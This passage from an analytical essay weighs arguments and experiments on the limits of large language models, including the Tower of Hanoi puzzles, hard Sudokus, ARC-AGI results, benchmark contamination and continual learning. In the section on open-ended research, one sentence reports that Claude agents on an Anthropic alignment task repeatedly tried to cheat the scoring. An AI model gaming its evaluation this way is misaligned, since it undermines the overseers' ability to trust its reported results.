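Like the universal approximation theorems, these results don't guarantee that training will find suitable weights. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge this about their own results. The upper limits are more robust, because training cannot produce a computation that no weights can express.

In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) trained small transformers to continue patterns produced by cellular automata. Each automaton had 20 cells, and a cell's next colour depended on five cells, which allows about 4.3 billion rules. Burtsev gave the network ten rows produced by a rule absent from its training data. A four-layer network predicted 96% of the cells correctly in the next row, but only 80% when it had to predict two rows ahead directly, and less than 75% for three or four. Even when Burtsev also gave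 it the rule, accuracy fell to about 75% at three rows ahead.

Depth explained much of the failure. When trained on several future rows at once, the networks needed 2, 4, 7 and 10 layers to predict one, two, three and four rows ahead. They all did better when they generated the rows one by one. The theory predicts this, but the trained networks used two or three layers for each further row, where a hand-built network could manage with one. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found the same pattern in a similar experiment. Most networks learned to infer unseen rules, but their accuracy dropped sharply as the number of steps grew. More depth, recurrence, memory and computation at run time all helped to a limited extent.

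### Do errors multiply?

Since 2023 LeCun has argued that writing one token at a time makes long answers unreliable. Suppose that each token has an independent probability e of introducing an error that later tokens cannot correct. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, the probability is about 0.90 for 100 tokens, 0.37 for 1,000 and 0.00005 for 10,000. On this view, chain of thought makes a correct answer less likely, because it adds tokens.

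The arithmetic is right, but errors are not independent. With an error rate of e = 0.001 per token, a hundred answers of 1,000 tokens contain about 100 errors in total. If the errors are scattered at random, about 37 answers have none. If they come in groups of ten, because the model either understands a question or doesn't, about 90 answers have none.

A model can also recover from most errors. It can't erase a token, but it can write that the previous line was wrong and try again. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each token and, while an error remains, a 5% chance at each token of correcting it. The share of tokens written while an error remains then levels off at 0.001/(0.001 + 0.05), or about 2%, however long the output.

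External checks help even more. A model could write the 1,000 tokens in ten parts of 100, with a program testing each part and allowing up to three attempts. Each attempt fails about 9.5% of the time. If attempts are independent and the program catches every error, all three attempts at a part fail less than 0.1% of the time, and the probability that the whole answer is correct rises from 0.37 to about 0.99.

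Formal proofs are a good test of LeCun's assumptions, because the proof checker Lean rejects a proof if any step is wrong. At e = 0.001, a model would write a 100,000-token proof without a mistake about once in 10⁴³ attempts. AI systems that produce long formal proofs must therefore have a much lower error rate or correct their errors, and they probably do both.

LeCun's argument is stronger where nothing checks the work. If an agent misreads an instruction at the start, its later steps may all be consistent with the mistake. Several attempts by the same model may also share a misunderstanding, and if so, my assumption that attempts are independent is too optimistic.

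### Errors that no model can avoid

Other proofs apply to every computable model, whatever its design. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use three of these proofs in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* to argue that hallucination, meaning a fluent but false answer, is inevitable.

The first proof lists all possible models and all possible questions. It then defines the "correct" answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so that every model is wrong at least once.

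The second concerns the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve. If a model misjudged whether a program halts for only finitely many programs, a programmer could add a table with the right answers for those programs, and the combination would solve the halting problem. The model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

The third limit is storage. There are far more ways to answer a long list of unrelated questions than there are models of a given size. For example, most records of 20 billion coin tosses cannot be reproduced by any model that takes up 10 billion bits.

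All three arguments are sound, but they explain little about ordinary false statements. The first relies on a truth constructed to differ from the models' answers. The second applies only if the answer must always be "halts" or "doesn't halt". If "I don't know" is also allowed, a simple program can avoid ever being wrong. It runs the given program for a million steps, then answers "halts" if the program has stopped and "I don't know" otherwise. The storage limit means that a model must lack some facts, but the model doesn't have to make them up.

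People face the same limits. Nobody can correctly answer the question "Will you answer no to this question?" with yes or no. Human memory is finite, and nobody is known to have a method for settling every case of the halting problem. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people escape a related limit, Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In their view, for any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, a mathematician can see that some sentence is true even though the system cannot prove it. But the sentence is only sure to be true if the system is consistent, and people have no general way to establish consistency, especially for their own reasoning.

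Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, adds a limit that comes from chaos. If small errors grow exponentially, better measurements extend a forecast only slightly. When errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by about ten days. Ganguly also sketches an argument that no algorithmic agent can always work out how far ahead its own predictions are reliable. Human forecasters have the first problem too, and nothing suggests they are free of the second. None of these limits separates LLMs from people, so none is a reason to think LLMs cannot match people.

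### Compression and the search for programs

Hector Zenil's objection, first published in January 2026 and since revised, concerns how LLMs learn. The revised version, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026), contrasts two ways of compressing data. One exploits statistical regularities, such as how often one symbol follows another. The other looks for a short program that generates the data. A statistical method does no better on the centre column of rule 30 than on coin tosses, whereas a learner that found the rule could predict every later cell.

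Solomonoff induction is the ideal form of the second method. It includes every program that could have produced the data and gives a program of L bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so a program 10 bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. No computer can carry it out exactly, but some researchers have proposed that LLMs approximate it. Zenil and colleagues reply that next-token training rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its data, and that nothing in this objective favours short programs.

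They tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on digit sequences generated by a collection of 177,591 programs. They compared the models with a simple code that predicts each digit from the frequencies of the earlier digits. A mixture of predictors that gives this code a weight of one tenth always assigns a sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the code does, so it can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind the code. After 24 digits, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. A gap of 36.5 bits means that the model gave the sequence about a hundred-billionth of the probability that the code did.

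This is good evidence that these models are not close to Solomonoff's ideal when they predict digits directly, but weaker evidence about what LLMs can infer. The models were much smaller than the leading ones, and they gave some probability to symbols that were not digits, so part of the gap may come from an unfamiliar format. They also had no chance to write down a hypothesis and check it, as a person looking for a rule would.

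A training objective also doesn't determine what method a network learns. Zenil and colleagues accept that an LLM may learn procedures that resemble programs. Burtsev's networks inferred rules they had never seen, and they could not have memorised 4.3 billion rules from 950,000 examples. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a stricter test with rule 30 and four other automata. During training, the experimenters hid a rule's output for some patterns of cells. The network could work out the hidden outputs only from the errors that wrong guesses caused in later rows. The paper concludes that transformers can learn rules this way, though the result applies to small networks trained on a narrow task.

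Zenil and colleagues also argue that there is no reason to expect a model trained only on its own output to improve. It stays the same if it copies its output perfectly, and copying errors may make it worse. They correct an earlier claim that outside data must always make up at least some fixed share of the training material. If the share is 1/2 in the first generation, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the fraction of the original error that remains after t generations is 1/(t + 1). This falls to 1% after 99 generations, even though the share of outside data shrinks towards zero. With shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, about 29% of the error would remain forever.

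Zenil and colleagues conclude that self-improvement requires "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit programs, equations or theories and testing them against something independent. A neural network that does this qualifies under their definition. An LLM that writes a program, runs it and revises it does at least a simple version of this, and reinforcement learning on checked answers supplies an independent test. They also say that OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable are no longer purely statistical LLMs. Their argument therefore applies mostly to systems trained only to match text, and gives little reason to expect that the systems of late 2026 will stop improving.

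### "It only predicts the next token"

This accurately describes how an LLM produces text, but the objection assumes that predicting a token must be a shallow task. The correct continuation of "7,919 × 6,841 =" is 54,173,879, and a model that has not memorised this product can predict its digits reliably only by doing something equivalent to multiplication. Likewise, predicting the next cell after several written-out rows of rule 110 means applying the rule.

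Producing one token at a time does not restrict which texts a model can produce or how probable each one is. The probability of any text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. The formula applies equally to a person typing, whose next word also has some probability given the earlier ones. It does not specify whether the writer is planning, calculating or repeating a phrase. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem about chain of thought covers networks that only ever produce the next token and can still solve every problem in P.

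Mohsin and colleagues make a more careful version of the objection, arguing that next-token training rewards text that sounds coherent and does not directly reward valid reasoning. This is a fair criticism of pre-training, but much less so of reinforcement learning on checked answers. Even there, a model can reach a correct answer through a bad argument unless a proof checker or similar program also tests the steps.

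## Controlled tests of reasoning and of adapting to new tasks

Theory can rule out some computations in a single pass through a model, but only experiments can show how trained models handle long or unfamiliar problems. Ordinary exam scores are poor evidence because a model may have been trained on the questions. Experimenters therefore either enlarge a familiar puzzle until memorized solutions no longer cover it, or invent tasks that have never been published.

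### The Tower of Hanoi experiment

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple took the first approach in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave reasoning models four puzzles of adjustable size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

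To move n disks, one moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The method is the same for any number of disks, so anyone who understands it for five knows how to move ten.

The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. With five disks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right. At around eight disks it began to fail nearly every time, and the accuracy of every other reasoning model tested also dropped to near zero beyond some puzzle size. Close to that size, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although much of their 64,000-token allowance was unused. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed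 at about the same size.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus took this as support for his argument since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but fail outside it. He thought the chances of such models reaching AGI "seem truly remote". But he acknowledged that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, which weakens the argument. He answered that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, which is a reasonable goal but a higher standard than matching a capable person.

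### Output limits, impossible puzzles and code

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the most widely shared reply. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, and The Decoder reports that the paper was never meant as a genuine rebuttal. Its objections still need an answer, and one is clearly correct.

In River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, several actors, each with an agent, have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people with six or more pairs, which is impossible, and marked the models wrong for not solving it. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with only solvable puzzles, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs.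 The 100-pair puzzle has a simple solution because the boat held four people, so two pairs can row over and one pair can row back until everyone is across after 197 trips. The model had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few safe moves.

The length of the answers, which Lawsen also blamed, explains little of the collapse. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13, yet the models collapsed at around eight disks, where the full list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggested that they were stopping early by choice, since one had written that it would break off "to avoid making this too long". Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved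 disks back and forth endlessly.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models may have remembered it. Still, the result bears on whether skeptics should test an LLM by itself. Lawrence Chan, a researcher quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should do so when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter. This returns to the disagreement over what "LLM" means, since Marcus would count the interpreter as symbolic help from outside the network.

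### Why accuracy falls so suddenly

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the experiment to nine puzzles and six models. The better models kept solving puzzles at higher levels of difficulty, with GPT-5 Pro solving about 80% of all the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. But only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, and almost every model failed at Sudoku from the start. Average scores across the nine puzzles fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels.

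Utsho and colleagues assume that a model which really reasons would get worse gradually, so that a sudden collapse is a sign of shallow pattern matching. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi contradicts this. It applies LeCun's arithmetic to moves instead of tokens, so the chance of a perfect solution is p to the power 2ⁿ − 1, where p is the chance of getting each move right. Suppose the player knows the method and slips once in 200 moves:

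| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves that could go wrong, so a small, constant error rate is enough to produce a collapse. It would also explain why giving the models the method did not improve their results, if they could already produce the method but made errors in carrying it out. A constant error rate does not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve. Something about the larger puzzle made the model less accurate or led it to try a different approach.

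If slips are most of the problem, then checking should remove most of it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using fairly small models without long chains of thought. Their scaffold made a fresh request for every move and included only what the model needed for that move. It threw away replies with warning signs, such as a wrong format, and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors are the same wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

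1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves, and the whole solution is correct about 99% of the time. Without voting, the model would probably fail within the first few hundred moves. However, Meyerson and colleagues had divided the task into steps beforehand. This is easy for a puzzle with a known method, but deciding on the steps is often the hardest part of a real job.

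### Hard Sudokus, and when to blame the architecture

Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, have more recent results. In April 2026 they gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 200 very hard Sudokus each, and 200 mazes in which the model had to draw the shortest path on a 30 × 30 grid. None of the three solved a single one. In October they gave newer models 50 of each:

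| Model, October 2026 | Sudokus solved | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 12% |

Some of the improvement may come from higher time and token limits, since Davis and colleagues specify these only for October. Even so, language models were solving such Sudokus by October, so it would have been wrong to conclude in April that they could not. The models still failed in several ways. Opus 5.5 ran out of tokens on 14 of the 23 Sudokus it failed. In the mazes, the models often drew a valid path that was too long, or typed a row of 29 characters instead of 30.

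The paper is mainly about a small specialised network with 800,000 weights. Davis and colleagues trained it on 1,000 Sudokus, and it solved 99.999% of 422,786 new ones. It is also a transformer, but it runs its four layers 16 times before deciding which digits to rule out, then repeats the process, guessing a digit when it gets stuck. When they let it run the layers only once before each decision, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 48%, and four times as much training did not close the gap. They also trained an ordinary language model, about a thousand times larger, to write the solution with no intermediate steps, and it solved none of 256 puzzles.

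This comparison can show a weakness in a design because the experimenters changed the design and kept the task the same. The result agrees with the theory of what a single pass can compute. One model's failure on a test is much weaker evidence, because the cause could be the architecture, the training, the token limit or the prompt, and a later model of the same general type may pass. A genuine success is more informative about what is possible, since it proves that the architecture can do that task, though not that it can do others. The specialised network is an example. Davis and colleagues trained it on a Sudoku variant with a snowflake-shaped board, using puzzles of up to 36 cells. It then solved only half of the largest puzzles, which had up to 60 cells, and gave wrong answers to 31% of them. The general-purpose models of October solved 96 to 100% of a sample of hard snowflake puzzles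 with no special training from the experimenters. The breakdown outside the training range that Marcus describes is therefore real, but here it affected the narrow network more than the LLMs.

### How the ARC tests work

Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure how efficiently a system learns, which is how he defines intelligence. He argues that skill at a fixed task does not measure this, because a developer can get almost any score by supplying enough training data or writing in enough knowledge by hand. He therefore needs tasks that are new to everyone and for which everyone starts with about the same knowledge. The ARC tasks use no language or facts about the world and assume only what he calls core knowledge, such as the ideas of an object, a number and a simple shape.

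In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then applies it to a new grid. Each task has a different rule. One rule, for instance, might be to turn every area enclosed by green cells yellow. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but combines several rules in one task or makes a rule depend on the context.

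ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, infer the goal and plan (Chollet, 2026). According to the blog ddxgz, there are 135 games, some public and the rest hidden from developers to different degrees. The score depends on which levels the player completes and how many actions the player needs.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* how it set the human baseline. It tried the games on about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People could solve every game, but not everyone solved every level. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it reflects somewhat better performance than an average person's.

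In July 2024 the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-1 had only just passed 40%, according to a list of announcements by ARC Prize. Scores then rose quickly, and the cost of getting them fell:

| Date | System | Test | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3 (preview) | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | about $4,500 a task |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 90.5% | $11.64 a task |
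| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 54.2% | $15.72 a task |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% | $13.62 a task |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% | not published with the score |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | $26,098 in total |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with adapter | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | $18,817 in total |

Models' scores fell almost to zero on the new version and stayed there for about six months. Then Astra with its adapter beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, using about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. The run cost $18,817, which is more than $139 a game because it covered only some of the 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted.

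### Model, scaffold or practice?

These gains could have come from a better model, a better scaffold, or training on similar games. The results make it possible to separate the effects of the first two fairly well.

With the adapter, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% when ARC Prize turned its reasoning setting off. In the standard set-up, where Astra keeps only the notes it writes, it scored 62.7% with the setting at maximum. Keeping its earlier reasoning helped Astra more than reasoning longer about each move. But the adapter contains no information about the games, so Astra worked out any rules it learned by itself.

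Other scaffolds did contain such information. According to Hacker News' *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, in April 2026 ARC Prize built as much human insight into a scaffold as it could and listed a score of 95.3%. A month later, a general-purpose agent with memory and the ability to run code got 5.2%. With the first scaffold, people had already done most of the learning that the test is supposed to measure. By July, a more general system called Tycho had reached 100% on the public games for $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho can generate a program that simulates the game, check it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. This is a general method for learning games, though its designers could look at the public games while they developed it.

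The model also made a large difference. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, both without an elaborate scaffold. If the standard set-up has not changed much since then, most of the rise to 62.7% came from the model. In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to keep track of the pieces and the plan. Marcus has long argued that intelligence needs symbols of this sort, and here a network produced them without anyone adding a symbolic component.

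Training on similar games is the hardest explanation to rule out. The test games were hidden, but the public ones had been available for months, and a developer could have modeled thousands more on them. According to a passage from Chollet's paper quoted on Hacker News, gains that come from "direct targeting" of the test are to be discounted as far as possible. Outsiders cannot check how far that is possible, because OpenAI does not publish its training data. This uncertainty matters more under Chollet's definition than under most others, because he counts all the experience a system has had, and a comparison of actions within a game leaves out everything before the game began. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that an LLM can learn an unfamiliar game with few actions, but weaker evidence that it learns as efficiently as a person overall.

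### Leaked answers and faulty questions

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, and it can raise the model's score. If a model has memorised 30% of the answers and can solve 60% of the remaining questions, it will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. Shojaee and colleagues found a hint of contamination in a mathematics competition for American school students. People did better on the 2025 test than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was easier, but the models did worse on it. The 2024 test had been online for longer, so it was more likely to be in their training data.

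The clearest case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that developers used for years to advertise their models. The model has to repair a piece of open-source software for each problem, and the project's own tests check the repair. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith recount that OpenAI's staff examined 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working repairs. The staff also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

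Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, while faulty tests lower it. The 59.4% is a share of only the problems OpenAI examined, all of which the model had failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a perfect programmer might have scored only about 84%. Scores near 80% were therefore close to the highest possible without memorised solutions.

Landgrebe and Smith compare these scores with SWE-bench Pro, which uses some code that was never public. Leading models solved only about 23% of its problems when it came out, against more than 70% for comparable models on the older test. As they admit, the new problems are also longer and harder, so these figures don't show how much of the gap is due to memorising. They are right that high scores on old public tests are weak evidence of ability. The objection applies much less to ARC-AGI-3, whose scored games were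 hidden, or to the Sudokus, which have so many possible starting grids that remembering solutions helps little.

### Open-ended research

In all these tests, somebody already knew the answer or could compute it. Some skeptics would accept all the scores and still say that an LLM cannot come up with a good new idea. Proofs of open mathematical problems are one kind of evidence against this view, but in mathematics the goal is fixed in advance and a program can check the result, and much other research has neither advantage.

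Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave an AI agent the main research question from each of two unpublished papers, whose authors then graded the agent's work. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a further run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and had six days and a budget of $3,000. The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers without help. The graders rejected both AI-written papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

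The agents' main weakness was judgement. They kept working on ideas that weren't working out. Their automatic reviews identified many of the faults that the graders later found, but the agents mostly failed to correct them. Both agents stopped after spending less than half of the money. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harder to please. But taste alone is unlikely to explain such low marks, and Kirgis and colleagues describe the failures specifically enough for others to test newer models for them.

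Agents have done much better when a program could score every attempt. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a weak model had to train a stronger one. The score, from 0 to 1, was the share of the stronger model's full ability that the training brought out. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The copies also repeatedly tried to cheat the scoring. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on computer code, and it made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models.

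A clear score may be only part of the explanation, because the agents also had to meet different standards. At Anthropic, they had to beat the result two people had achieved in a week, while Kirgis and colleagues' graders judged the papers as conference reviewers would.

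## Controlled tests of learning in use, data needs and models of the world

Skeptics object to LLMs' fixed weights, which prevent lasting learning during use. They also object that LLMs need far too much data and that predicting sequences doesn't teach a network how the world works.

### Why the weights stay fixed

Training a network on something new can damage its existing abilities, because many abilities share the same weights. Take a toy network that multiplies two inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, it correctly outputs 2 when both inputs are 1. Now suppose a developer trains it to output 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at 1, because an input of 0 makes its weight irrelevant. The network then outputs 4 for the original inputs. The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would give the correct output in both cases,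 but the new example fits any value of w₂.

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a network that learned to add one to a number and then lost that ability while learning to add two. Researchers call the problem catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, which is easier to do in an occasional large training run than after every conversation.

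*In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes another drawback of changing a model's weights, which it considers more important than computing time. After its release, a model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes outside approval, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. The paper therefore proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file, though one of the eight steps in its argument is unresolved. Even if the method works, a model that behaves differently after learning may need new safety tests, even though its file is unchanged.

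### Notes in place of memory

A model can learn without changes to its weights from the text in its context window, which is the text it can read at one time. A few examples are often enough to teach it a new rule, but it loses the rule when they leave the window. Agents therefore save notes in files and search them later.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not accept a long context window as long-term memory. They call it a "capability contortion", because a strength in one area hides a weakness in another, and they expect it to fail on tasks that build up days or weeks of context. In their test of long-term memory, a model must, for instance, name someone the user met yesterday or produce a balance sheet in a format discussed earlier in the week. Learning associations is worth 4 points, remembering the gist of stories and events is worth 3, and exact recall is worth 3. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored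 0 out of 10.

Later papers debate how much the zero should count. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that with ten equal weights a system loses only a tenth of its score for having no lasting memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the totals with averages that fall further when one score is very low. For example, the ordinary average of nine scores of 100 and one of 0 is 90, but their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is 0. Both papers use the scores from October 2025, so they add no evidence about the models of late 2026.

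How well notes work as a substitute depends on what the system has to learn. They work for a name or a client's preferred format, but much less well for a skill such as reading X-rays, which a radiologist learns over thousands of cases and cannot fully write down. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) supports a distinction of this kind. It tested models on a series of new subject areas and on facts that changed over time. Methods that only changed the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Compressing the context saved computation but did little to help the models learn. The paper concludes that a scaffold can handle some kinds of change, while others require new weights.

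### Experiments that update the weights

In 2025 researchers at MIT built a system called SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material. The model, with about 7 billion weights, reads a passage, writes down what follows from it, and trains on those notes. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that help the model answer questions later without seeing the passage. The model answered 47% of these questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages in sequence, it did worse on questions about the earlier ones.

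Some of the same researchers then found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on examples someone else has written, even when both teach the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already gives some of the time, so it changes the model's other behaviour less. In January 2026 they used this finding to make a model retain what it would otherwise learn only temporarily. The model first answers with a worked demonstration in its context, then trains to give similar answers without it. One model learned several skills in a row this way without losing the earlier ones.

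These experiments used ordinary transformers, so fixed weights are a choice about how to run LLMs rather than a property of the architecture. But the experiments covered only short sequences of tasks and fairly small models. No published experiment comes close to testing whether a model can accumulate experience as an employee does over years in one job.

### The words a child hears

A 13-year-old has typically heard fewer than 100 million words, though estimates vary between families. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. Assuming about 1.3 tokens per word, that is some 280,000 times as much language as 100 million words. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish this figure for their latest models.

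LeCun points out that children also learn by looking. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. This comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, close to the size of Qwen3's training text at four bytes per token. He concludes that text provides too little knowledge about the world. But the comparison greatly overstates what a child learns from vision, since each moment looks almost the same as the one before. People blind from birth learn to talk and reason without any of this visual data.

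The gap shrinks when the comparison is limited to what a child learns, since Qwen3's data also covered law, medicine, programming and over a hundred languages. Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train models on at most 100 million words. On a test of English grammar, the first winner did about as well as Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The winner was trained on the same text many times over, which no child does, and in later contests entries that used more computation tended to score higher. Even so, learning grammar does not seem to require trillions of words. But no BabyLM entry comes near a frontier model in broad knowledge or difficult reasoning.

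In 2024 researchers at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn by one small child. The network matched words to the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A network can therefore learn some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience. Learning in an interactive world may also help a network generalise. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* describes an experiment in which software agents learned the same language either from still pictures or in an interactive 3D world. The agents from the 3D world handled new combinations of words much better. According to the post, however, controlled experiments have produced little evidence that grounding language in this way improves a language model's performance on text alone.

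The contrast is starker for physical skills. Transformer's article reports that its author passed a driving test after 50 supervised hours. Waymo's driving software has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, the learner would have driven 1,500 miles in 50 hours, less than a hundred-thousandth of Waymo's road miles. The 50 hours don't include the years the learner had already spent seeing, moving and riding in cars. The same article states that LLMs cannot drive, which is no longer quite true. In September 2026, a general-purpose LLM drove a car around a parking lot, according to Slashdot's *Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (2026).

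### Does evolution count as pre-training?

Defenders of LLMs often reply that evolution was an enormous training run for people too. If so, pre-training gives a model what a baby already has at birth, and the fair comparison is between what each learns afterward.

The size of the genome limits this reply. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, over a thousand times as much. The genome also has far too little room to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so it must pass on mostly general plans for the brain's wiring, how it learns, and what a baby wants or attends to. In AI, the closest equivalents are the architecture, the learning algorithm and the rewards, which people design before pre-training starts. A reader's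 comment under *What cognitive science can learn from AI* concludes that pre-training is a poor stand-in for evolution and that LLMs lack biases humans are born with.

That is probably right about pre-training on facts, since nobody inherits facts. But evolution is still relevant to the comparison, because it produced a baby's learning method through a very long search. The genome's small size also suggests that a much more efficient learning method could be short enough to write down, although a short program can still be very hard to find.

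The need for data matters less if a model requires large amounts only for its initial training and can then learn new tasks from little data. Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that this can happen. The need for data remains a serious handicap where large collections of examples do not exist, as with one company's internal practices or the feel of a wet plate in a robot's hand.

### Planets without Newton

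In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², which also explains tides and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

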